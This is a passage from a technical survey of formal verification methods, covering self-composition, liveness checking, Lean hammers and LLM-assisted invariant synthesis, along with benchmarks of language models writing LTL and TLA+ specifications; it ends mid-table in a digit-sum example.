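Checking secrecy requires comparing runs of a program, but an ordinary program verifier checks one run at a time. In 2004, Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk described a workaround they called self-composition, which combines two copies of the program into one larger program so that a pair of runs of the original becomes a single run of the larger one.

Suppose a program takes a public number l and a secret number h, and computes

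output = l + (h mod 2)

The output must not depend on h. The composed program has separate variables for each copy:

1. Assume l₁ = l₂.
2. Set o₁ to l₁ + (h₁ mod 2).
3. Set o₂ to l₂ + (h₂ mod 2).
4. Assert o₁ = o₂.

The assertion is an ordinary safety property, and an SMT solver quickly finds a violation. The output is 0 for (l, h) = (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so anyone who knows l can tell from the output whether h is odd. If the program computed l + (2h mod 2) instead, the assertion would hold, because 2h is always even. A system that tracks secrecy labels would still mark this output as secret, since h appears in the formula.

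Loops make the method harder to use. Suppose the program adds l to a running total n times, where n is also public. If the second copy starts only after the first has finished, the verifier needs an invariant that states exactly what the first loop computed, namely n · l. If the copies alternate, one iteration each, the verifier needs only the much simpler invariant that the two totals are equal. But when a secret affects the number of iterations, the copies can run different numbers of them, and somebody has to decide how to match the iterations.

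For properties with only "for all" quantifiers over runs, the main drawback of self-composition is slower checking. Its assertion also doesn't cover runs that never finish, so a program can still leak a secret by failing to stop. But generalized noninterference requires that a suitable third run exist for any two runs. No assertion about the two given runs can express this, so a checker must find the third run itself or get it from the user.

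### Looking for a repeated state

To check whether a finite system guarantees service, a model checker looks for a loop in which a client keeps waiting. In 2002, Armin Biere, Cyrille Artho and Viktor Schuppan turned this search into a safety check.

Their method adds a monitor to the system. At some step, the monitor saves a copy of the current state, and the checker tries every possible choice of that step. The safety property is that the system never returns to the saved state while client 2 has been waiting the whole time. Here is a violation by a server that keeps giving the lock back to client 1:

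| Position | True propositions | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | |
| 1 | r₂ | |
| 2 | r₁, r₂ | Saves a copy |
| 3 | h₁, r₂ | |
| 4 | r₂ | |
| 5 | r₁, r₂ | Finds the saved state again and reports an error |

The server can repeat positions 2 to 4 forever, so client 2 may never get the lock.

The monitor also has to ignore loops that the fairness assumptions exclude. If client 1 crashed while holding the lock, the system could stay in the state at position 3 forever, but the assumption that client 1 always releases the lock rules this out. So the monitor records whether the lock has been free since it saved the copy, and reports an error only if it has. The loop in the table meets this condition. As in Lamport's semaphore example, weak fairness permits the loop but strong fairness does not, because the step that gives client 2 the lock is possible at positions 2 and 4 but not at position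 3.

For a finite system, this method finds every violation, although the saved copy can square the number of states. In an infinite-state system, the check can pass when it should fail, because client 2 can starve behind an ever-growing queue without any state repeating.

One remedy is to compare only a finite part of the state. For example, the monitor can record which clients are ahead of client 2 at some moment, then track only whether each is still ahead. These facts have finitely many combinations, so if client 2 starves while the server keeps granting the lock to others, some combination must recur after a further grant. The monitor reports an error when that happens.

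If the server keeps requests in order, every grant permanently removes one of the noted clients from the line ahead of client 2, so no combination can recur after a grant and the check passes. If the server puts newcomers first, the noted clients stay in line while it serves one newcomer after another, and the monitor reports an error.

A report no longer proves that client 2 starves, because two different states can match in the part that the monitor compares. Someone also has to choose that part and usually supply an inductive invariant.

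### Checking small instances

Bounded checking reduces the system rather than the property. It limits the search to a few clients, or to the first few steps of each run, and searches that space completely. Macedo and Pacheco used this approach to add hyperproperties to Alloy, a modelling language in which users describe a system with sets and relations. In their extension, a formula can begin with "for all runs" or "for some run" and still quantify over reviewers, articles or clients. Their tool, HyperPardinus, translates the model and the formula into a finite-state system and a HyperLTL formula.

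The rich language, Alloy, makes models much easier to change. An existing low-level model of a robot finding its way across a 10 × 10 grid lists the permitted moves position by position, and its developers generated it with Python scripts. In Alloy, one short rule describes a move left, and adding an obstacle changes only the list of obstacles.

HyperPardinus offers two search engines. One enumerates the system's states and can handle infinite runs. The other examines runs only up to a fixed length, which leaves some formulas undecided, such as "always p" when p has held so far. This engine can treat undecided formulas as true (the optimistic reading) or as false (the pessimistic reading). If a property fails even on the optimistic reading, the violation is real, provided that the partial runs can continue, but a property that passes only on that reading may still fail later.

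The conference system from Macedo and Pacheco's earlier example shows the effect. The table shows how long the faster engine took to reach a definite verdict on generalized noninterference for two articles, with a 200-second limit.

| How the editor decides on an article | Does the property hold? | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most favourable review | Yes | 4.8 s | No verdict |
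| Picks any of the article's reviews | Yes | 6.0 s | No verdict |
| Picks from the reviews of all articles | No | 0.8 s | 1.0 s |

The tool finds the leak easily in both sizes, but with a third reviewer it can no longer confirm that a good design is safe. Even a confirmation would cover only the sizes checked. Alloy's users accept this limit because they expect most design errors to show up in small instances.

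HyperPardinus's largest test was SNARK, a published design for a queue that several processes can use at once. SNARK must be linearizable, which means that for every concurrent run, there exists a run that performs the same operations one at a time, with the same results, and keeps the order of any two operations where one finished before the other began. This requirement is again a "for all" followed by a "there exists". HyperPardinus found a known bug in the original design in 19 seconds but could not verify the corrected design within the time limit.

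Earlier models of SNARK replaced linearizability with a stricter condition that was easier to check. Suppose a process starts to remove an item from an empty queue, and another process adds one before the first has finished. The first may then report that the queue was empty. Linearizability permits this because the operations overlapped, but the stricter condition does not. The researchers had to restrict their models by hand to suppress such false alarms. Self-composition and the saved-state check don't have this problem because they preserve the meaning of the property they transform.

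SNARK also shows how a transformation can make errors unreadable. One existing tool reported the bug as a list of numbered true-or-false variables from its solver, and another as a run of 47 states. HyperPardinus translated the solver's answer back into the terms of the Alloy model and displayed a run of nine states. A language model could probably make more use of the nine-state run than of the numbered variables, though Macedo and Pacheco did not test that.

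### Hammers

In a proof assistant, the same approach applies to one proof step at a time. A hammer takes a goal, negates it, adds facts that may help, and translates everything into the language of an automatic prover. If the prover derives a contradiction, the hammer rebuilds the argument as a proof that the proof assistant checks, so nobody has to trust the translation or the prover.

Functions are a major obstacle, because SMT solvers work mainly with first-order formulas. He, Zhang and Gupta (2026), in *crush*, present a hammer for Lean that treats each function as an individual object and introduces a symbol, app, for applying it. Take a scheduling policy that gives turns to clients 2 and 1 alternately, and an operation "delay" that shifts any policy by one step:

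σ(n) = 1 + (n mod 2)

∀τ ∀n. delay(τ)(n) = τ(n + 1)

The goal is delay(σ)(4) = 2. The variable τ ranges over functions, so the second formula is higher-order. The translation names the alternating policy p and produces three first-order formulas, the last of which is the negated goal:

∀n. app(p, n) = 1 + (n mod 2)

∀t ∀n. app(delay(t), n) = app(t, n + 1)

app(delay(p), 4) ≠ 2

The solver sets t to p and n to 4 in the second formula, which gives app(delay(p), 4) = app(p, 5). By the first formula, this equals 2, which contradicts the third.

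He and colleagues proved in Lean that this treatment of functions is sound, meaning that if the translated formulas contradict each other, so do the originals. The converse fails because the new objects need not include every function, just as Henkin's general models may leave out some predicates. A true statement can therefore have a first-order countermodel. The solver may also return a false counterexample when it lacks the definition of some function. The translation does not cover Lean functions whose result type depends on their argument.

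On 754 proof obligations, most of them from verifying programs and distributed protocols, crush succeeded on 709 when the solver's answers were taken on trust, and on 693 when it also had to produce a proof that Lean accepted. The best competing tactic that produces such proofs, Lean's built-in *grind*, proved 641, though it was much faster on the obligations that both could prove. Crush could rebuild most proofs even though the solver often can't output a full record of its reasoning, for instance about arrays. Replaying the solver's steps gave only 241 checked proofs, but in most other cases Lean's own tactics could find a proof from the facts the solver had used.

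In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) tested a hammer on a much larger scale. Their Vampire-Hammer sends goals to Vampire, an automatic prover for first-order and higher-order logic. The hammer uses the first fifth of its time for higher-order search, which usually succeeds early or not at all, and most of the rest for first-order search. Vampire records the substitutions it makes and the order of the parts of each formula, so Lean can replay every step as a small lemma.

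Vampire-Hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, within ten seconds each. It was the only tool in the comparison to prove 21,158 of those. Together, the tools proved 124,854 theorems, or 64% of the full set.

These figures overstate what a user can expect on a new theorem, because Bodingbauer and Kovács gave every tool the theorems that the original proof had used. Somebody proving a new theorem would first have to find the useful ones among Mathlib's more than 200,000. The benchmark also consists of mathematical theorems, which may differ from the obligations that arise in checking software. Even so, about half of a large library of higher-order mathematics needed no proof text beyond a list of useful facts.

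Hammers, which are tools that send proof goals to automatic provers, can make proofs harder to follow. In *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory*, Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2025) applied automatic provers to a 45,004-line development that starts from the axioms of set theory and reaches results such as the irrationality of √2. The provers could prove 82% of its 41,738 subgoals, and replacing the longest possible passages with prover calls cut the text to about 46% of its original size.

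One 311-line proof, which splits into three cases and then nine, became a single call with a list of 11 facts. A reader of the short version can hardly tell that there are cases. This matters little to people who only use the theorem, but more to someone who wants to learn from the proof or adapt it to a changed definition.

### Testing, solving and proving in one tool

A multi-modal verifier combines the SMT solving of an auto-active verifier with the interactive proofs of a proof assistant, and adds testing. Velvet is one such verifier for programs with loops and mutable variables. It runs inside Lean, so everything it has to prove is an ordinary Lean theorem that users can try to prove with any Lean tool.

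One example is a program that decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet turns the program and its annotations into 15 theorems, and solvers and Lean's automatic tactics prove 14 of them. The remaining theorem is the number-theoretic fact that a number greater than 1 is prime exactly when no number from 2 to its square root divides it. A person or an AI prover can prove this in Lean without reasoning about the program's loop.

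*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, a system built around Velvet. A language model writes a specification from an English description, then a program with loop invariants. Before anyone attempts a proof, LeetProof runs the program on random inputs and checks each invariant at every iteration.

In one test, a program counts how often a number in an array is followed by a smaller one. The correct invariant states that the counter equals the number of such drops seen so far. When Feng and colleagues changed "equals" to "is less than", random testing immediately produced a counterexample. After testing, solvers prove what they can, and a model attempts the rest in Lean. Feng and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with proof attempts, which took far more time and money even for simple tasks.

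One experiment compared LeetProof, which used GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 writing Lean functions and proofs directly. Both approaches had the same specifications and a budget of $5 for each of 50 programming problems.

| Outcome | LeetProof | Lean only |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof within the budget | 28 | 17 |
| Program with an incomplete proof | 18 | 30 |
| Incomplete proofs that a stronger prover later finished | 18 | 23 |
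| No program that passed the checks | 4 | 3 |

The stronger prover, an AI system for Lean called Aristotle, finished every proof that LeetProof had left incomplete, so the 18 programs were correct and their proofs were incomplete only because the budget had run out. Aristotle also failed to finish seven of the Lean-only proofs, which suggests that splitting the work leaves easier theorems to prove.

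The Lean-only method still completed four proofs that LeetProof did not, including one for a program that reverses only the letters in a string. A recursive function handles this task naturally, while a loop that moves inwards from both ends needs a complicated invariant.

The problems were small, and Feng and colleagues had used 15 of them while developing the system. The lead was narrower with Claude Opus 4.6, at 10 to 7 on 25 problems. Newer models have since replaced both models used in the comparison, and Feng and colleagues expect stronger models to improve the Lean-only method too. They argue that cheap tests will still save money, because rejecting a wrong invariant in seconds avoids a proof attempt that would fail even with a very good prover.

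### Finding invariants with IC3

All these methods eventually produce safety properties, and proving a safety property of an unbounded system requires an inductive invariant. IC3, an algorithm Aaron Bradley published in 2011, breaks the search for one into small questions. It looks for a state that is consistent with everything learned so far but can reach a violation in one step. In the Ivy example, one such state is where a client holds a lock that the server still records as free.

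IC3 then searches backwards for a way to reach this state. If the search arrives at a starting state, the protocol is unsafe. If it arrives at a state that nothing leads to, IC3 adds a clause that excludes that state. These clauses make up a series of descriptions, each covering at least the states that the protocol can reach within a certain number of steps. When two neighbouring descriptions become identical, that description is an inductive invariant.

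A good clause excludes many similar states at once. In a circuit, a state is a list of bits, and IC3 can generalize by dropping the bits that don't matter. States in TLA+ contain sets and functions, and there is no equally simple way to generalize them. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose the clauses instead. For the bad state above, a model might propose the invariant that the user had to add in Ivy. Model checkers test every proposal, and the algorithm decides which ones to keep. If the model proposes nothing useful, the algorithm can exclude the bad states without generalizing, so it always reaches an answer eventually on a finite instance.

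In two-phase commit, several computers vote on whether to complete a transaction. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to write the whole invariant at once, with 13 to 26 clauses per attempt, and had not succeeded after 44 attempts. Many of its clauses were correct, but it often added the overly strong claim that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some computer has not voted yes. An abort can also happen when a computer votes yes and then crashes. The failed check did not identify the wrong clause, so the model kept switching between variants. When IC3 controlled the search, it used the same model only twice and finished in 171 seconds.

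Cao and colleagues tested their system on 29 protocols, including several lock servers.

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3 with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 |
| IC3PO, which uses IC3 without a language model | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 |

The weaker model did better with IC3 than the stronger one did without it. On easy protocols, however, IC3 mostly adds time. For a simple lock server, IC3 with Claude Opus 4.6 took 60 seconds, the model alone took 9, and IC3PO took less than one. IC3PO works in restricted first-order logics and is often the fastest choice when a protocol fits one of them.

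The hardest protocol was a version of the one MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent while servers join and leave. The search took 75 minutes and found 15 clauses beyond the safety property. Some place "there exists" inside "for all". For example, one requires every majority of a certain group of servers to contain a server that is sufficiently up to date. None of the four older tools in the comparison solved this protocol.

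The search checks only finite instances, so its result could fail with more servers. Cao and colleagues therefore used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, to prove each of the 29 invariants for any number of participants. AI agents did most of this work. For the MongoDB protocol, they produced a proof of more than 3,000 lines, none of it written directly by a person. The unbounded guarantee thus depends on AI's ability to write proofs, which advocates of rich logics also rely on, but the agents started with an invariant that had already passed every check on a small instance.

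## Can language models write temporal specifications correctly?

All three views depend on the formula matching the requirement. Supporters of decidable logics would expect models to make fewer mistakes in a small language such as LTL, where solvers can also help find them. Supporters of rich logics can answer that models already write code in programming languages with far more features, so they should be able to write TLA+ too.

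Tests of whether language models write temporal specifications correctly usually start from English sentences paired with reference formulas. In LTL, a program can grade the answers exactly, because it can decide whether two formulas imply each other. If the reference is G ¬(h₁ ∧ h₂), the answer ¬F(h₁ ∧ h₂) counts as correct, since it is true of exactly the same runs. If the answer implies the reference but the reference doesn't imply the answer, the answer is too strong and rejects some acceptable runs. If only the reference implies the answer, the answer is too weak and accepts some bad runs.

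### Where LTL translations go wrong

Danso and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to grade answers in this way. They took 306 sentences from Little Tricky Logic, a collection built around common misunderstandings of LTL, and 141 from textbooks. Every prompt listed the propositions to use, so the models mainly had to get the structure right.

The prompts came in three styles. A minimal prompt named the operators, and a detailed one added a grammar and a definition of each operator. The third turned translation into a programming task. It defined a Python class for each operator and a function that evaluates formulas on traces, and the model had to fill in a formula that made the program print "TRUE" for exactly the right traces.

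Danso and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula, to produce traces that satisfy or violate one, and to write formulas with past-time operators, which refer to earlier positions in the trace. For example, if O means "now or at some earlier position", then G(h₁ → O r₁) means that client 1 never holds the lock without having asked for it. LTL can express this without O, as ¬h₁ W r₁, but past-time formulas are often shorter or closer to the English. The table gives average accuracy over the models tested in each style.

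| Prompt style | Future-time formulas | Past-time formulas | Judging traces | Producing traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 43.9% | 61.3% | 58.9% |
| Detailed | 32.1% | 45.5% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Python | 46.2% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 68.9% |

Much of the large apparent improvement with Python comes from differences in which models took part. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two best translators, used only Python, and the GPT models never used it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash translated sentences in all three styles. Compared with the detailed prompt, Python raised Claude's score on future-time formulas by 3 to 5 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by less than 2. On judging traces with worked examples in the prompt, Python lowered Claude's score from 78% to 63%. The Python average for judging traces is high largely because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 98% and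 100%.

Many of the failures came from malformed outputs or wrong propositions, not from mistakes about time. With the detailed prompt and worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 235 formulas that were equivalent to the reference and 182 that were not. Another 458 outputs had one of those defects, so NuSMV could not compare them with the reference. Claude's reported accuracy was 28%, but it was 56% among the formulas that NuSMV could compare. GPT-4o, which had only 11 outputs that NuSMV could not compare, scored 53%. The detailed prompt may have contributed to the failures, because it forbade past-time operators in one sentence and listed them as allowed in the next.

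Danso and colleagues describe past-time formulas as slightly harder for models, yet the models' average scores on them are higher in every style. The two sets contain different sentences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of past-time operators. The data give no good reason to avoid these operators.

The errors that do concern time are mostly errors of scope, in which an operator covers too much or too little of the formula. Guaranteed service for client 1 is G(r₁ → F h₁). If the parentheses move, the result is

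(G r₁) → F h₁

which only says something about runs in which client 1 is waiting at every position. Any run that starts with client 1 idle satisfies it, whatever the server does later. A parser accepts both formulas, and they contain the same symbols in the same order. Danso and colleagues also found models using F in place of G and misplacing "after the last state in which" a proposition holds.

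Those models are now old. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones as part of a system that turns English requirements into controllers for machines. A program generated 897 random formulas with different meanings and 578 rewritings of them. Fixed rules turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models paraphrased the result, producing 5,900 sentences in all. The sentences refer to propositions only as "prop 1", "prop 2" and so on, so a model can't go wrong by misunderstanding what the propositions stand for.

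| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Success fell as the English got longer and as the formulas became more complex by several measures. One measure is temporal depth, the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. G(r₁ → F h₁) has depth 2, because F is inside G. Another is the size of the smallest Büchi automaton for the formula. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the machine passes through certain states infinitely often. For G(r₁ → F h₁), two states are enough, "no request is open" and "a request is open", and the machine accepts if it keeps returning to the first. The automaton needs more states when it must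 track more about the past of a run, even if the formula is short.

These are real difficulties with temporal structure, since the task tested nothing else. But random formulas are a severe test, because they nest up to nine operators deep, whereas the formulas people write rarely go beyond two or three. Faulty English paraphrases also initially accounted for a good part of the models' apparent failures. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points.

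Requirements from industry are less deeply nested but leave more unsaid. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 of them from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o translated only 49 correctly, although it picked out 98.5% of the propositions. One requirement concerns a navigation system with two modules. While it uses both (d), the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings (a), "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns (e). GPT-4o's answer and the reference were, in simplified form,

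G((d ∧ ¬e) → a)

G(d → (a U e))

Ma and colleagues count the first formula, GPT-4o's, as wrong because it lacks "until". But the reference is also questionable, which makes exact grading against it less reliable. U requires that e eventually happen, and the English does not imply that the GPS signal will come back. The weak until, W, would avoid this. If the system stays in dual mode until e occurs, GPT-4o's formula has the same effect as the version with W.

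In the paper's own system, the language model breaks a requirement into a tree of scopes, conditions and propositions, and fixed rules then turn the tree into LTL. This system translated 88.4% of the aerospace requirements correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in assembling a whole formula at once.

### Linking words to a system

After picking out a phrase, a model must work out which variable it refers to. Tests that supply the propositions or use placeholders skip this second step, called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that tests the steps separately. It has three settings: a search-and-rescue robot, a traffic-light controller and a warehouse. In the warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" should become deliver(bench, loading_dock),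 and "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should become search(wine_glass).

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences with placeholders (best system) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding a single phrase (best result) | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding every phrase in a sentence (best result) | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together (best system) | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

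The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence of how well models handle difficult formulas, because the thousands of sentences share only 43 patterns. When Bayat and colleagues gave VLTL-Bench's requirements to Claude Opus 4.7, it got at most 76% right. The scores in the last row are probably too high. The warehouse score is higher than the share of warehouse sentences in which every phrase was grounded correctly. The row's scores are also almost the same as those from a separate test that a wrong formula can pass, since the formula only has to accept one given trace and reject another.

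A model that links "long chair" to the wrong object would make the same mistake in TLA+ or Lean, so grounding failures are not evidence against LTL in particular. The models tested were also small and old (the newest was GPT-4.1-mini), and few engineers would call a bench a "long chair". A project can give the translator a list of variables and their meanings, though English and colleagues found that a full description of the setting helped GPT-4.1-mini only in the warehouse.

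Danso and colleagues found a less consistent effect when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements, such as when a user must log in again. The model got 38% to 59% right when given the propositions and 40% to 47% when it had to choose them. In the second case, however, people matched its choices to the reference by hand before grading. Even after this matching, misplaced temporal operators were still the main source of error.

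### Writing a whole TLA+ module

An LTL translator writes one formula about a system that somebody else has described. Somebody writing TLA+ usually describes the system too. A module for a 12-hour clock, a standard first example, contains three definitions:

HCini: hr ∈ {1, …, 12}

HCnxt: hr′ = (if hr ≠ 12 then hr + 1 else 1)

HC: HCini ∧ □[HCnxt]_hr

Here hr is the hour and hr′ is its value after the next step. The symbol □ means "always" in TLA+, and the brackets also allow steps that leave hr unchanged. HC therefore describes a clock that starts at some hour and moves on by one whenever the hour changes. TLC reads a separate configuration file that specifies which formula describes the system, what values any constants have, and which properties to check. For this clock, the file lists HC as the system and HCini as an invariant, so TLC checks that the hour stays between 1 and 12.

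In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write TLA+ modules from English descriptions. They gathered 1,300 specifications from public repositories, 403 of them with a working configuration file, and used 100 whose systems have more than one reachable state for the test. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, and human reviewers judged 83% of a sample fully faithful to the original module and 3% unfaithful. Each model had one attempt at each module and no access to the TLA+ tools.

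A module had to pass the TLA+ parser and then TLC, run with the original configuration file. In a second round, Bisharat and colleagues gave the language models the names of the constants and properties in that file.

| Model | Parses | Correct | Correct with names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29% | 1% | 4% |
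| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 0% | 2% |

Mismatched names account for most of the gap between the first two columns. The first three models failed in 270 of 300 attempts, and in 174 of those failures the module parsed but did not match the configuration file. For the hour clock, for example, one model wrote the clock's behaviour correctly but declared the range of hours as a constant called Hrs, which has no value in the file, and called the whole formula Spec instead of HC. As a result, TLC stopped before checking anything.

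That failure reveals almost nothing about temporal logic and little about the model. The prompt had told every model to include constants and a formula named Spec. The published description of the clock gives the names HCini and HCnxt but not HC, so a model could only have guessed that name. A competent engineer with the same instructions would probably have failed too.

Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 26% when given the names, so mismatched names were not the only problem. Some names may still have been mismatched, since the added information covered constants and properties but not necessarily the main formula. Of the 300 modules in the first round, 61 did not parse, and 21 contained temporal formulas that TLC could not accept. Only 44 had neither of these problems nor mismatched names. Of those, 30 passed, six reached a deadlock, three violated a safety property, and five crashed or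 ran out of time or memory. None violated a liveness property, but too few modules got far enough to show that models handle liveness well.

Accuracy was also much lower on harder specifications. The same three models together scored 25% on basic specifications, which describe a single process with simple data, and 2% on both intermediate and advanced ones. Advanced specifications use features such as fairness, refinement and temporal properties. However, 91% of the advanced modules failed on parsing or names before TLC could evaluate them, so the low score doesn't show whether models can handle these features. Advanced specifications are also longer, with a mean of 209 lines in the full collection compared with 17 for basic ones, so they have more names to match and more places for a syntax error.

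### When a pass means little

TLC checks a generated module against properties that the module itself defines, so a pass can be vacuous. Bisharat and colleagues therefore graded the results of the three strongest language models under several rules.

| Rule | Share of 300 modules that count as correct |
|---|---|
| Passes TLC, with names supplied | 18.7% |
| Passes TLC | 10.0% |
| Also changes state and checks a property of the system's behaviour | 4.0% |
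| Passes TLC and a "mutation" test | 1.7% |

The first row comes from a fresh set of modules, and the other rows all come from grading the same 300. Eighteen of the 30 passes fail the third rule. Nine of these describe systems that never leave their initial state, like a lock server that satisfies mutual exclusion because it never grants a lock. In the other nine, TLC checked only that variables have values of the right type. The original specification may be at fault in these nine, because its configuration file decides which properties TLC checks. Even in the correct clock, HCini is little more than a type check.

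The mutation test replaces each invariant with the constant TRUE and runs TLC again. If the run now fails, as it did for five modules, Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the invariant was meaningful. But every system satisfies TRUE, so the replacement can cause a failure only if the module also uses the invariant's definition elsewhere, as the clock uses HCini to set its first hour. The test also counted 12 passes as failures because those modules had only temporal properties, which it could not handle. The figure of 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many modules check useful properties. The 4.0% figure is more informative, though it rests on only 12 modules.

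### Starting from examples, code or error messages

Results for the same model can differ widely between tests. An earlier study from the same group, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), used comments from 26 published specifications as the descriptions and put three worked examples in the prompt. All 26 of GPT-5's modules parsed, and seven (27%) passed TLC, compared with 4% in TLA+-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each produced three modules that passed. The two tests used different specifications and different prompts, so it is unclear which caused the gap.

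The study also tested 25 open-weight models with four prompting methods. Only one method, which leads the model through a module part by part, produced any passes, with 56 in 650 attempts. The other three produced none, but between 97% and 99% of their failures came from the test environment, for instance because TLC could not find files that a module imports. The experiment therefore can't show that the successful method is better.

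An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passed 14 times with that method, twice as often as GPT-5 did with plain examples. The study presents this as evidence that training in reasoning matters more than size. But it did not screen for vacuous passes, so the small model may have passed more often because its modules specified less.

Many of the parsing errors were superficial. Models wrote the mathematical symbol ∧ where TLA+'s parser expected the two characters /\, ended lines with semicolons as in C or Java, or left out the row of equals signs that closes a module. Bisharat and colleagues attribute these errors to the scarcity of public TLA+ code for models to learn from, compared with C, Java or Python. A short clean-up program could correct many of them, and constrained decoding, which English, Simon and colleagues used for LTL, could prevent others.

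Other projects start from source code instead of English. SysMoBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well language models write TLA+ models of real systems from source code. According to *TLA+-Bench*, language models handle small systems but struggle with large ones. Specula, which won a competition run by the TLA+ Foundation in 2025, translates code into TLA+ in stages, looks up material to help fix errors, and uses TLC's error messages to repair the result. Its specification of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, took about an hour and a half of manual work.

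Code specifies many details that English leaves open, such as what the variables are and what happens when a message gets lost. But a model of the code describes what the system does, including its bugs, so somebody still has to state what the system should do.

Feedback makes a large difference. In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 used TLC's counterexamples to repair every protocol that failed at the first attempt. This result can't be compared directly with TLA+-Bench, because the model was newer and could choose its own names, and TraceFix checked a fixed set of safety properties instead of properties the model had to define. Still, most of the failures in TLA+-Bench were errors that TLC reports in one line, such as a constant without a value, and a model that could read the message would have had a good chance of fixing them.

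### Is TLA+ harder for models than LTL?

The best recent model scores 69% on LTL, against 26% for the best result in TLA+-Bench, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The LTL figure is for single formulas with given propositions, while the TLA+ figure is for whole modules that must fit a hidden file. The models are also about a generation apart. The gap therefore doesn't by itself favour writing specifications in decidable logics. A fair comparison would give one model the same requirements, names and number of attempts in both languages.

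The choice of logic affects how well anyone can test the answers. A program can decide whether two LTL formulas have the same meaning, so an LTL benchmark needs to fix only the propositions. No program can do this for TLA+ modules in general, so TLA+-Bench had to check each module against a list of named properties, which let names dominate its results and made vacuous passes possible. Developers face the same limitation when they want to know whether two TLA+ modules written by different models always agree.

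There is little evidence about liveness and fairness in either LTL or TLA+. LTL tests contain many formulas with "eventually", but they rarely check whether a model would add a fairness assumption that a requirement depends on but doesn't state. In TLA+-Bench, most of the modules that needed fairness never ran.

### Requirements about several runs

Every formula and module in these tests describes single runs. No model in these studies had to write a HyperLTL formula, so the results can't show whether models would write secrecy requirements correctly.

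Writing properties of multiple runs would introduce new mistakes. Suppose the requirement is that client 2 must learn nothing about client 1's private data. The writer must choose between strict observational determinism and the more permissive generalized noninterference, and the English requirement does not settle which is right. For generalized noninterference, the order of the quantifiers also matters. "For any two runs there exists a third" lets the third run depend on the other two. If "there exists" comes first, a single run must match the private data and the observations of every run, which is impossible if any two runs have different private data.

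Grading would be harder as well. Finkbeiner and Hahn's undecidability result implies that no program can always tell whether two HyperLTL formulas are equivalent when "there exists" follows "for all", as in generalized noninterference. A benchmark could instead check each answer on small systems whose correct verdicts are known. The two designs of Macedo and Pacheco's conference system would suit this, because only one of them satisfies generalized noninterference, while the strict form gives the same verdict for both.

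## Can language models write rich specifications for programs?

LTL formulas and TLA+ modules describe how a system behaves over time, but programmers more often write contracts for individual functions. Most contracts relate a function's inputs to its outputs and need no temporal operators. Some are rich in how they describe data. They can define mathematical functions recursively, describe pointer-linked structures in memory, and state lemmas about both. A larger vocabulary could help or hurt, because a model can make a mistake in each extra definition.

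### Specifying a sum of digits

The verifier Frama-C can check C programs against annotations written in a language called ACSL. *Beyond Basic Specifications* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ACSL's limits with a C function that adds up the decimal digits of a number, so that 407 gives 11. The function repeatedly adds the last digit of num to a running total, sum, and divides num by 10, dropping the remainder, until num is 0.

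A simple contract could have the precondition num ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result is at least 0 and leaves the same remainder as num when divided by 9. That is true of every digit sum, but for 407 it would also accept 2 or 20. The contract has to say "the sum of the digits", and ACSL's basic constructs have no term for that. Since a 32-bit integer has at most ten digits, somebody could write out a sum of ten terms, but it would be hard to read and awkward to use in a proof. A recursive definition takes two lines:

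D(0) = 0

D(n) = (n mod 10) + D(⌊n/10⌋) for n > 0

The postcondition is then result = D(num). The definition also provides the loop invariant. If num₀ is the value that num had at the start, then before and after every iteration

sum + D(num) = D(num₀)

| Iterations completed | sum | num | D(num) | sum + D(num) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
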